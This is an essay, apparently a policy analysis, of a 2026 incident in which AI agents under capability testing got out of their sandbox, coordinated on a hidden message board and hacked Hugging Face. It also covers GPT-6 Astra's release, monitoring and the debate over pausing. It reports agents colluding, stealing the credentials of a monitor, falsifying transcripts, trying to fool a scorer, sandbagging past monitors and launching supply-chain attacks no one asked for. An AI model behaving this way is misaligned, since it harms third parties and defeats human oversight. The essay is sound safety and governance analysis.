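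OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests to measure the full extent of the models' capabilities. It also ran the agents without the standing instructions that tell its released products to stay within bounds, and without "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour weren't running on these tests either. The remaining safeguards were isolation, ordinary security monitoring and the staff who responded to alerts.

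Depending on so few layers is risky during capability tests. The developer runs these tests because it doesn't yet know how capable the model is, so it can't know how strong the remaining safeguards need to be.

### From the first signs to the break-in

In May, during training, agents began leaving notes for one another in a shared internal service. By 26 May some had used a flaw in that service to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this around the same time. In late June, agents gained administrator control of the service. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

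The service crashed on 4 July. Investigators found the next day that agents had taken it over. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. By early 8 July, agents were on the internet again, and they later escaped their isolated environment through another unknown flaw. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its production servers and copied four private code repositories.

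Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Hugging Face went to the local police before it knew whose agents were responsible. It announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised another alert, this time about agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI staff connected the two events on 20 July, told Hugging Face and began shutting down the tests.

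Less than three hours after the 19 July alert, agents had read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. This is the most direct evidence that the layers were not independent. An intruder with a monitor's credentials may be able to interfere with the monitor, so when isolation fails, monitoring can fail too. Some of the agents active that day ran on another unreleased model from the same family as Astra, though OpenAI says Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident.

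Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. Staff or monitoring tools had detected part of the problem in May, on 27 June and on 5 July. The response failed each time, partly because the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't know about the agents' message board or didn't see why it mattered.

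### How one agent's discovery helped the others

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) uses the agents' messages and written reasoning to describe the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found an unofficial message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those then took part in the attack.

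An invented example shows why the message board mattered so much. Suppose that isolation holds against any one agent 99.9% of the time. The chance that at least one of 1,200 agents gets out is:

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ = 0.70, or 70%

Only about one of the 1,200 agents escapes on average if they can't communicate, but if that agent can tell the others how it escaped, all of them may follow. METR found that some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the rest.

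Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI says that no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to copy, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR's explanation fits the evidence better, because the agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers. They expected the scorer to reject answers obtained in the wrong way, but METR understands that OpenAI had never built that check.

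METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately read. Both statements could be true if METR read a different record, but a monitor is unreliable if the record it reads has been falsified. METR warns that its data were incomplete and that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

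CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for solutions they reached by exploiting their surroundings, which made the model more likely to do it again. OpenAI had also trained the research model during the weeks when agents had the message board and unintended internet access. The isolation failure in May therefore probably weakened the model's alignment, and that weakening then contributed to the isolation failure in July. Multiplying the failure rates of separate layers does not account for this kind of feedback.

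### Whether the safeguards on released products would have prevented it

Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the incident. Its classifiers would have flagged the dangerous answers in ExploitGym, and auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it checked. When OpenAI gave the models a released product's instructions and supporting software, their tendency to attack surrounding infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

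The tests are good evidence that the July agents were much more dangerous than the same models would have been in a released product. They are weaker evidence that the product's safeguards would have prevented an attack, because a security tool had also flagged the agents on 27 June and the run continued. As a rough guide, a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven of 700 attackers, and one agent that shares what it finds may be enough for an attack to succeed.

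The classifiers would have flagged these agents partly because ExploitGym's tasks require exploits. Vetted defenders in OpenAI's Daybreak programme also ask for exploits, and OpenAI relaxes its blocking for them. The nearest commercial equivalent of the July incident is an agent that gets stuck on a legitimate security job and attacks someone else's system to finish the job. The classifiers would help least there, and OpenAI would depend more on alignment, monitoring and the auto-review it recommends to customers.

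### The replay and the escape of 20 September

Before the incident, OpenAI did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. It has since built a monitoring system with several stages. Probes that require little computing check the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to models that read its reasoning and actions. If those models also flag a case, AI investigators examine it and can alert a person. Diario TI reports that the system also passes on a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag, in case they miss unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* says the monitoring now covers every reinforcement-learning run and test of models at least as capable as Astra. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, says the monitoring requires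 about 20% more computing.

Business Today describes a replay of the July incident in which this system raised its alert more than 30 hours before the break-in. OpenAI is probably right that its staff would have had time to intervene, but the replay was a favourable test because OpenAI had expanded the system after studying this incident, and recorded agents can't change their behaviour in response to the new monitors. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check of the result.

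On 20 September, a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. This escape is better evidence because nobody had planned it.

| Layer | July | 20 September |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Failed | Failed |
| Monitoring for misaligned behaviour | Not running | Flagged the escape within 15 minutes |
| Human response | Staff let a run continue after the 27 June alert and began containment on 20 July | A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, and stopping the work took two and a half hours |
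| Result | Break-in at Hugging Face | Limited internet access |

In September, defence in depth worked roughly as its supporters say it should, because monitoring caught what isolation had failed to stop. But an ordinary mistake had caused isolation to fail again less than four weeks after OpenAI described its stricter network controls. OpenAI had warned in its August report that agents would find such mistakes.

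OpenAI paused some of its most advanced work after the September escape. It also added a central control that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the project has no off switch of its own, according to ITHome's account of OpenAI's November safety post. This removes most of the delay after someone decides to stop a run, but it doesn't help if the people on call decide to let the run continue, as they did on 27 June.

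### Astra and the decoy targets

OpenAI used ExploitGym's hardest tasks to test whether its models would repeat the July behaviour. It added decoys that imitated the security infrastructure around the test and checked whether a model would attack them instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks properly. In a separate test, Astra also never tried to get around auto-review after it blocked an action.

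OpenAI ran the decoy tests in a simulated environment without active cyber safeguards, so the 56% doesn't show how often Sol would do this in normal use. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI revised the model's system card to clarify how the decoy test relates to Astra's training and to the July incident. In the revised card, OpenAI warns that the absence of failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should consider evidence that models can recognise when they are being tested.

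Even without that problem, a result of zero leaves a lot of uncertainty. If OpenAI had run 100 independent tests (an invented number) and seen no attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% by the rule of three. Among 20,000 agents, that would mean up to 600 attempts.

In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal OpenAI coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is a much smaller improvement than a drop from 56% to zero, but probably a better guide to behaviour in ordinary work. OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor than Sol, though largely in tests where it had told the model to avoid detection.

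### UK AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks

UK AISI's results are less reassuring. The institute tested an early version of Astra in simulations with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In some runs, the model carried out a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software or services the real target relies on. Nobody had asked it to, and the targets were outside its assignment. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

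Reports of Astra's system card give a different figure for UK AISI's tests, 60 of 499 challenges, or 12%. The 29.2% probably comes from a different or narrower set of tests, or from another version of the model, because if only 60 of the 499 challenges led to an attack and UK AISI ran each challenge equally often, at most 12% of the runs could contain one. Neither figure measures how often Astra would make such an attack when an ordinary customer uses it with the safeguards on.

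Sol may also have attempted attacks more than 6.3% of the time and failed at some, since completing an attack takes skill. So the comparison doesn't prove that Astra is less well aligned than Sol. But a better-aligned model can be more dangerous if its attempts succeed more often. The results also support the system card's warning, because a model that never attacked OpenAI's decoys did attack forbidden targets in another simulation.

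### Safety cases for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety documentation for frontier training runs that would ideally amount to a full safety case. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff operate them, and the investigation of misaligned behaviour. ITHome reports that by November OpenAI was asking for stronger evidence of alignment throughout training and accepted that this would slow its releases.

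A safety case for the July tests would have needed to claim, roughly, that the agents couldn't reach the internet and that, if they did, someone would stop them before they harmed anyone. Writing that down wouldn't have revealed the unknown flaws that the agents later used. But agents had reached the internet by the end of May, so the first half of the claim was false. On 27 June, the people on call would have had to explain why the run was still safe, and continuing would have been harder to justify.

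This works only if someone has the authority to stop a run when its safety case fails. OpenAI's August plan partly meets this condition. OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

Outside assessment matters because OpenAI would still be judging its own safety cases. ITPro reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring on the company's largest reinforcement-learning run. California's lawsuit alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The allegation is unproven, but if OpenAI has records of even a fraction of that number, assessors could learn a great deal from them about how often each layer fails and which layers fail together.

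### Whether needing a monitor is a reason not to release

OpenAI calls alignment its primary protection against unauthorised action and treats monitoring as an additional one. It now monitors all use of Astra that involves tools, including customers' use. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, the user may have to review the action before the model continues. For customers who connect to Astra through their own software, the task stops. OpenAI says monitoring "cannot replace good alignment" and hopes future models will never trigger it.

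Opponents of the release can reply that a company shouldn't sell a model that needs a monitor to catch it hacking people. Mowshowitz raises a similar objection to releasing models that undermine their own safeguards. The objection is strongest where the monitor's success depends on how the model behaves. The July agents wrote openly in their reasoning about deceiving the scorer, which makes them unusually easy to catch. Suppose that a monitor stops 90% of a model's unauthorised attacks when the model makes no effort to hide them, but only 30% when it conceals them. The monitor would then be weakest against the behaviour people have most reason to fear, and tests on open misbehaviour would not reveal this.

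But no developer can test alignment well enough to rule out rare failures, and monitoring finds failures that the tests missed. A rule against releasing any model that needs a monitor would forbid the release of almost any capable agent, and it would give developers a reason to claim that their models didn't need one. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI's leaders think even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

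A developer can check how much it relies on a monitor by asking whether it would still release the model with the monitor switched off. If it would, the monitor is an extra layer and can only help. If it wouldn't, the monitor is one of the main safeguards, and the developer needs strong evidence that it works against a model that tries to evade it. Astra seems closer to the second case. Its alignment results are encouraging but mixed, isolation offers little protection once customers give an agent access to their systems, and OpenAI has to relax the cyber classifiers for the defenders who do the riskiest work.

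The monitor also has to be fast enough. In July, the agents broke in more than 30 hours after they escaped. A model ten times faster would need about three hours, only slightly longer than OpenAI took to stop the run in September. The 35-second control protects OpenAI's research systems, but in ChatGPT and Codex the decision may fall to a user who knows much less about the agent's behaviour than OpenAI's security team and may already have approved several harmless actions that day.

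## What developers have done at the Critical threshold

### From the first warning to the release

OpenAI released Astra 28 days after it began to suspect that the model was Critical. On the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of new test results, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. OpenAI announced this the next day and paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments, limited network access and better protection for the model's weights. It also began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent inside the company.

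Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have had the power to approve or refuse its next steps. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes a White House official who said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. The administration was still designing a process for evaluating models before release, and companies didn't yet know how long a review would take or who would have access to the models. Members of Congress were trying to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

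On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Much of its other work with Astra was also on hold until staff could move it to more secure systems, with safety and alignment research taking priority. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying the work would stay stopped for "as long as it takes". According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused any development over safety concerns.

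OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it rated Astra Critical and, in the same post, judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but reserved the most advanced cyber work for a small group of testers and, later, for defenders in Daybreak Blue.

The case for releasing Astra this way is that most customers have no use for an exploit. If the safeguards work, OpenAI can sell the model's useful capabilities while restricting the dangerous ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on a test of everyday computer work and took roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes. Withholding the model entirely would have denied every customer that improvement in order to stop a few attackers.

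### Whether OpenAI followed its own rule

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development at the Critical threshold until it has specified a Critical standard for its safeguards and security. It also expected to update the framework first. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* called it "a living document" in April 2025, but OpenAI was still using the same version when it released Astra more than 16 months later.

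Whether OpenAI had specified a Critical standard is harder to settle. Its publications before and shortly after the release contain these pieces of one:

| Date | Publication | What it offers towards a Critical standard |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Preparedness Framework | Examples of safeguards for High only |
| May 2026 | Frontier Governance Framework | Leaves OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks to the Preparedness Framework |
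| 7 August 2026 | Warning about Astra | A list of security controls for internal work |
| 18 August 2026 | Disclosure of the training pause | More detail on isolation and monitoring, and a promise to "evolve" the framework |
| 1 September 2026 | Critical rating | Two goals that the safeguards must meet |
| 3 September 2026 | System card | Descriptions and tests of Astra's safeguards |
| 29 September 2026 | Training guidelines | Recommended practices for reinforcement learning |

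OpenAI therefore released Astra without publishing a Critical standard. It came closest on 1 September, when it wrote that its safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious people from using Astra to develop exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or to attack hardened targets from start to finish. The safeguards must also rapidly detect and contain dangerous actions Astra takes on its own.

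These are sensible goals, but a standard would also define which results count as failure. Suppose an expert finds a universal jailbreak after 100 hours. OpenAI might regard that as a failure to "robustly prevent" misuse, or it might fix the jailbreak and go ahead with the release. It released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as High, while knowing of six universal jailbreaks, so we can't assume that finding one would have stopped Astra's release.

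The guidelines of 29 September are more specific. The Indian Express reports that they recommend keeping tamper-proof records of agents' activity, setting limits that block a training run, and building alerts that can pause a run automatically. The guidelines came 26 days after the release and cover only reinforcement learning.

In OpenAI's defence, the rule requires it to specify a standard but doesn't require it to publish one. The company says it set new safety and security requirements before it restarted the large run. Those requirements may have amounted to a Critical standard for training, although outsiders have only a summary. But they concerned the environment in which OpenAI trains future versions of Astra, and a public release needs its own standard.

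The order of events also supports the argument that OpenAI's duty to halt never began. OpenAI announced the Critical rating and the finding that the safeguards were sufficient in one post, so it never officially had a model that it rated Critical and considered inadequately protected. That reading would make the rule nearly useless, because any developer could keep working while it tested a model, then announce both conclusions together. The framework partly guards against this by requiring additional safeguards during development for a model that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, but the duty to halt begins only at the threshold. Mowshowitz demands safeguards and pauses before the threshold, which would close this gap.

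It isn't clear that the two-week pause was an attempt to follow the rule. Fortune treats it as the pause the framework had promised. On 18 August, OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. In the September post, it wrote that it had paused training for two weeks after the incident to harden its training infrastructure. Neither post gives the pause's start date. If the pause began before the night of 6 August, it can't have been a response to OpenAI's conclusion about Astra.

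The reason for a pause determines when it should end. A company that paused because of a security incident can resume once it has repaired its systems, but one that paused because of the model's capability should wait until it has safeguards that are good enough for that capability, which could take much longer or prove impossible.

OpenAI seems to have complied with the rule only on a generous reading, although it did accept real delays. That reading will matter again, because the same duty to halt applies to Critical models in biology and AI self-improvement. If a future model reaches Critical in biology, where the evidence for safeguards at that level is weakest, OpenAI could follow its own precedent by pausing part of the work, setting requirements that outsiders can't read in full, and announcing the rating and the finding that its safeguards are sufficient at the same time. Employees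 who think this breaks the framework can report it, and OpenAI promises to investigate, but the framework offers outsiders no comparable procedure.

### OpenAI's confidence and its critics

OpenAI bases its finding on tests of Astra's refusals, alignment and monitoring, and on having delayed the model to improve them. It also disclosed on the day of release that when it pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without the monitors noticing. This weakens monitoring as a safeguard and could also make the capability ratings less reliable, because they depend on the model performing as well as it can.

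Some critics would have preferred no release at all. TechRadar's opinion piece *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'* quotes Sam Altman as saying that "no one fully understands the consequences" of such capable AI. Altman meant this as a reason for caution, but a company that doesn't fully understand a model's consequences will struggle to show that it has reduced the risk of severe harm far enough. A customer can decline to use Astra but would still be exposed to people who misuse it.

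Axios left open whether the precautions OpenAI and others have taken would be enough for more powerful models, which will work for longer with less supervision. Outside assessors may eventually help answer that. OpenAI signed its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire more than ten weeks after Astra's release, so work under those agreements can't have informed the decision to release it.

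### Locked away, not removed

The public version of GPT-6 Astra appears to be the same model that was rated Critical, in a different configuration. When OpenAI published Astra's cyber scores on 1 September, it noted that they reflected Daybreak Blue access and not the default settings. The abilities that made Astra Critical are still in the model, restricted by refusals, classifiers and account checks. Anyone who gets past those safeguards may reach them. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) describes the public version as Astra "minus the part that had earned it the rating". That is a fair description of what an ordinary customer gets, but it makes the release sound safer than it was.

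Astra is therefore a test of layered safeguards at the Critical level, because OpenAI left the dangerous ability in the model. If OpenAI had removed it, the public version might have fallen below the threshold, and its release would have shown little about whether layers can contain a Critical model. OpenAI judged the layers to be enough for release to ordinary customers, but not enough to give those customers the model's full cyber ability. It also required people to qualify for restricted access before they could use that full ability, and the framework counts restricted access as a type of safeguard.

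The conditions of a release can change after the decision. On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. The framework requires OpenAI to reassess a released model if a significant change in how people use it means the old Safeguards Report no longer reasonably applies. An always-on agent has more time to do damage than one that answers a question and stops, and its owner is less likely to be watching. OpenAI describes dots as built on existing model and agent capabilities, which may well be true, but the safeguards have to suit how the model is used as well as what it can do.

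When OpenAI added that appendix, it had stopped training and testing its most capable models because one of them had reached the internet on 20 September. The pause was narrow. OpenAI stopped work on its next models while it prepared or offered new uses for Astra, which it had already rated Critical. The two decisions don't necessarily conflict, since Astra had finished its training and customers use it with all its safeguards on.

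### Access for selected organisations

Anthropic took a more cautious approach in April 2026, when it made Claude Mythos Preview available only to selected organisations. Unlike Astra's refusals and classifiers, this restriction prevents most attackers from even trying a jailbreak, because they have no account. To misuse the model, they would have to steal an account or the weights, or already work for one of the organisations.

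An example with invented figures shows how much restricting access could help. Suppose 10,000 people at the selected organisations can use a model, and each year one in 2,000 turns dishonest or loses control of an account. That makes five dangerous accounts a year. Now suppose the developer releases the same model to 100 million people, and one in a million wants to use it for a serious attack. The public version's safeguards would have to stop 95 of those 100 attackers to do as well as restricted access. If one person in 100,000 is an attacker, the safeguards would have to stop 995 out of 1,000.

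The real gap may be smaller, because a developer will probably place fewer restrictions on trusted organisations. Each of the five dangerous accounts could then get nearly all of the model's help, while some of the attackers who get past the public safeguards would get only part of it. Restricted access also does less to prevent harm by the model itself than to prevent misuse. A bank's honest security team can still lose control of an agent, although a developer with 50 customers can monitor each one more closely than a developer with 100 million.

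The main drawback of restricted access is that the developer chooses who can defend themselves with the best tools. If the developer includes the companies that make browsers and operating systems, everyone who installs their updates benefits. A hospital that depends on obscure software gains much less, because those with access may not be looking for flaws in it. Restricted access also becomes less useful as other developers catch up, since attackers can then use a comparable model that is open to everyone.

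OpenAI, by contrast, released GPT-5.5 to the public in the same month and reserved only some cyber abilities for trusted users. UK AISI counts GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview as part of the same jump in cyber ability, so the two companies may have faced similar dangers, though they used different rating scales. UK AISI's experts then developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. That supports Anthropic's choice to limit access, because far fewer people could have exploited a similar weakness in Mythos Preview. It doesn't show that any criminal found or used the weakness in GPT-5.5.

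### One model with two sets of safeguards

In June, Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach. It sold one model as two products, Claude Fable 5 with stronger safeguards and Claude Mythos 5 with fewer. Axios describes the June release as a safer version of Mythos and quotes Dianne Penn, who leads product management for research at Anthropic, as saying the company was being "deliberately more conservative". Anthropic did the same on 1 September, within a few hours of OpenAI announcing Astra's rating, when it launched Fable 5.1 and, for selected organisations, Mythos 5.1.

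Anthropic judged that its layers were enough to make Fable safe for the public, and that the model without some of those layers was suitable only for customers it trusted. OpenAI makes much the same distinction between ordinary Astra and Astra with Daybreak Blue. Using two product names makes the distinction easier for customers and regulators to follow, but no more secure. A jailbreak that defeated all of Fable's safeguards would give an ordinary customer something close to Mythos. Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so much depends on how well Fable's safeguards work.

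Anthropic and OpenAI released their models in different orders. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April and sold a guarded model to the public about two months later. This gave defenders time to look for flaws before everyone else had access, and let Anthropic learn from a small group of known users. OpenAI released the guarded Astra to the public while only a small group of testers had its full cyber abilities, so most defenders had no head start. The order matters little if the safeguards on the public version hold, but if someone defeats them in the first month, Anthropic's order is clearly better because some defenders have already had two months to fix flaws.

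### Keeping GPT-6.1 Astra back

Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing Astra. The company had planned to release the newer version to the public in October, but in internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

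This decision suggests that OpenAI considers its other safeguards sufficient only for a model that rarely attempts unauthorised actions. The company already had classifiers and a monitor that could stop Astra's unauthorised actions. If it had thought those layers were enough whatever the model tried to do, it could have applied them to GPT-6.1 Astra and released it on schedule. This fits OpenAI's description of alignment as the primary protection and monitoring as an additional one. The case for releasing Astra therefore depends heavily on Astra's alignment tests, which a model may recognise as tests.

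The 20 September escape probably contributed to OpenAI's caution. In August, the company had said it was designing its network controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet. The escape came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run under the new requirements. ITHome reports that after the escape, the company stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

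OpenAI had judged those requirements good enough to resume training, but at least one part of them soon failed. Within the same week, OpenAI also found Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. That finding concerned mostly different safeguards, and the monitoring did catch the September escape, so the mistake about the training requirements doesn't prove the release finding wrong. But it is a reason to want outside evidence for such findings.

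Withholding a model prevents customers from misusing it, but OpenAI would still have to guard against theft and unauthorised action as long as it kept a copy. Withholding one model also doesn't necessarily delay the next for long. By November, OpenAI was publishing test results for GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Pausing when competitors do not

Anthropic once promised to pause training powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Axios reports that the company withdrew that promise in February 2026, when it updated its Responsible Scaling Policy, the equivalent of OpenAI's framework. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

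Anthropic argues in its new policy that if one developer pauses to add safeguards while others continue without strong ones, this "could result in a world that is less safe". OpenAI's clause on marginal risk is similar, but it concerns lowering safeguards after a competitor's release, while Anthropic's exception is about pausing and depends on how far ahead the company is.

This argument isn't very convincing when applied to misuse in the near future. An attacker who can use a careless company's model doesn't need a careful company's. If the careful company pauses, the attacker is no better off, and the world avoids whatever risk the careful company's next model would have added.

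The argument is stronger for a pause of several years. The company that pauses may lose customers, money and staff, and careless companies may be the first to build the next, more dangerous models. Those companies would also have more influence over the industry's habits and over governments. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and again for 11 days in September, and it still released Astra between the two pauses. This suggests that a company can withstand a short pause, but it is little evidence of how it would fare if it stopped for a year because nobody knew how to make a Critical model safe.

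Suppose three companies are within two months of one another and none considers that a significant lead. If all three followed Anthropic's rule, none would have to pause, even if all of them thought their safeguards were inadequate and would gladly stop if the others did. Only the leading company could have a duty to pause, and it could escape that duty by deciding that its lead was too small.

An agreement to pause together would avoid this. According to Axios, Anthropic called for a global pause in AI development in a June post, which is consistent with refusing to pause alone. OpenAI says it will work with other developers on voluntary standards, with or without government support, and will advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. OpenAI's leaders have proposed shared capability limits, which would be one such approach. According to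 the Kyrgyz news agency 24.kg, Jakub Pachocki wants developers to stay below the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a specific level.

Under that proposal, a careful company that stopped at the limit wouldn't fall behind, provided its competitors kept to the agreement and someone could check that they had. Developers would also have to say in advance what they needed to achieve before going further, which OpenAI's framework failed to do for Critical models. But better monitoring of AI behaviour wouldn't by itself show that a model's safeguards could withstand a skilled attacker, so a model could pass Pachocki's first test and still be too easy to jailbreak for a public release.
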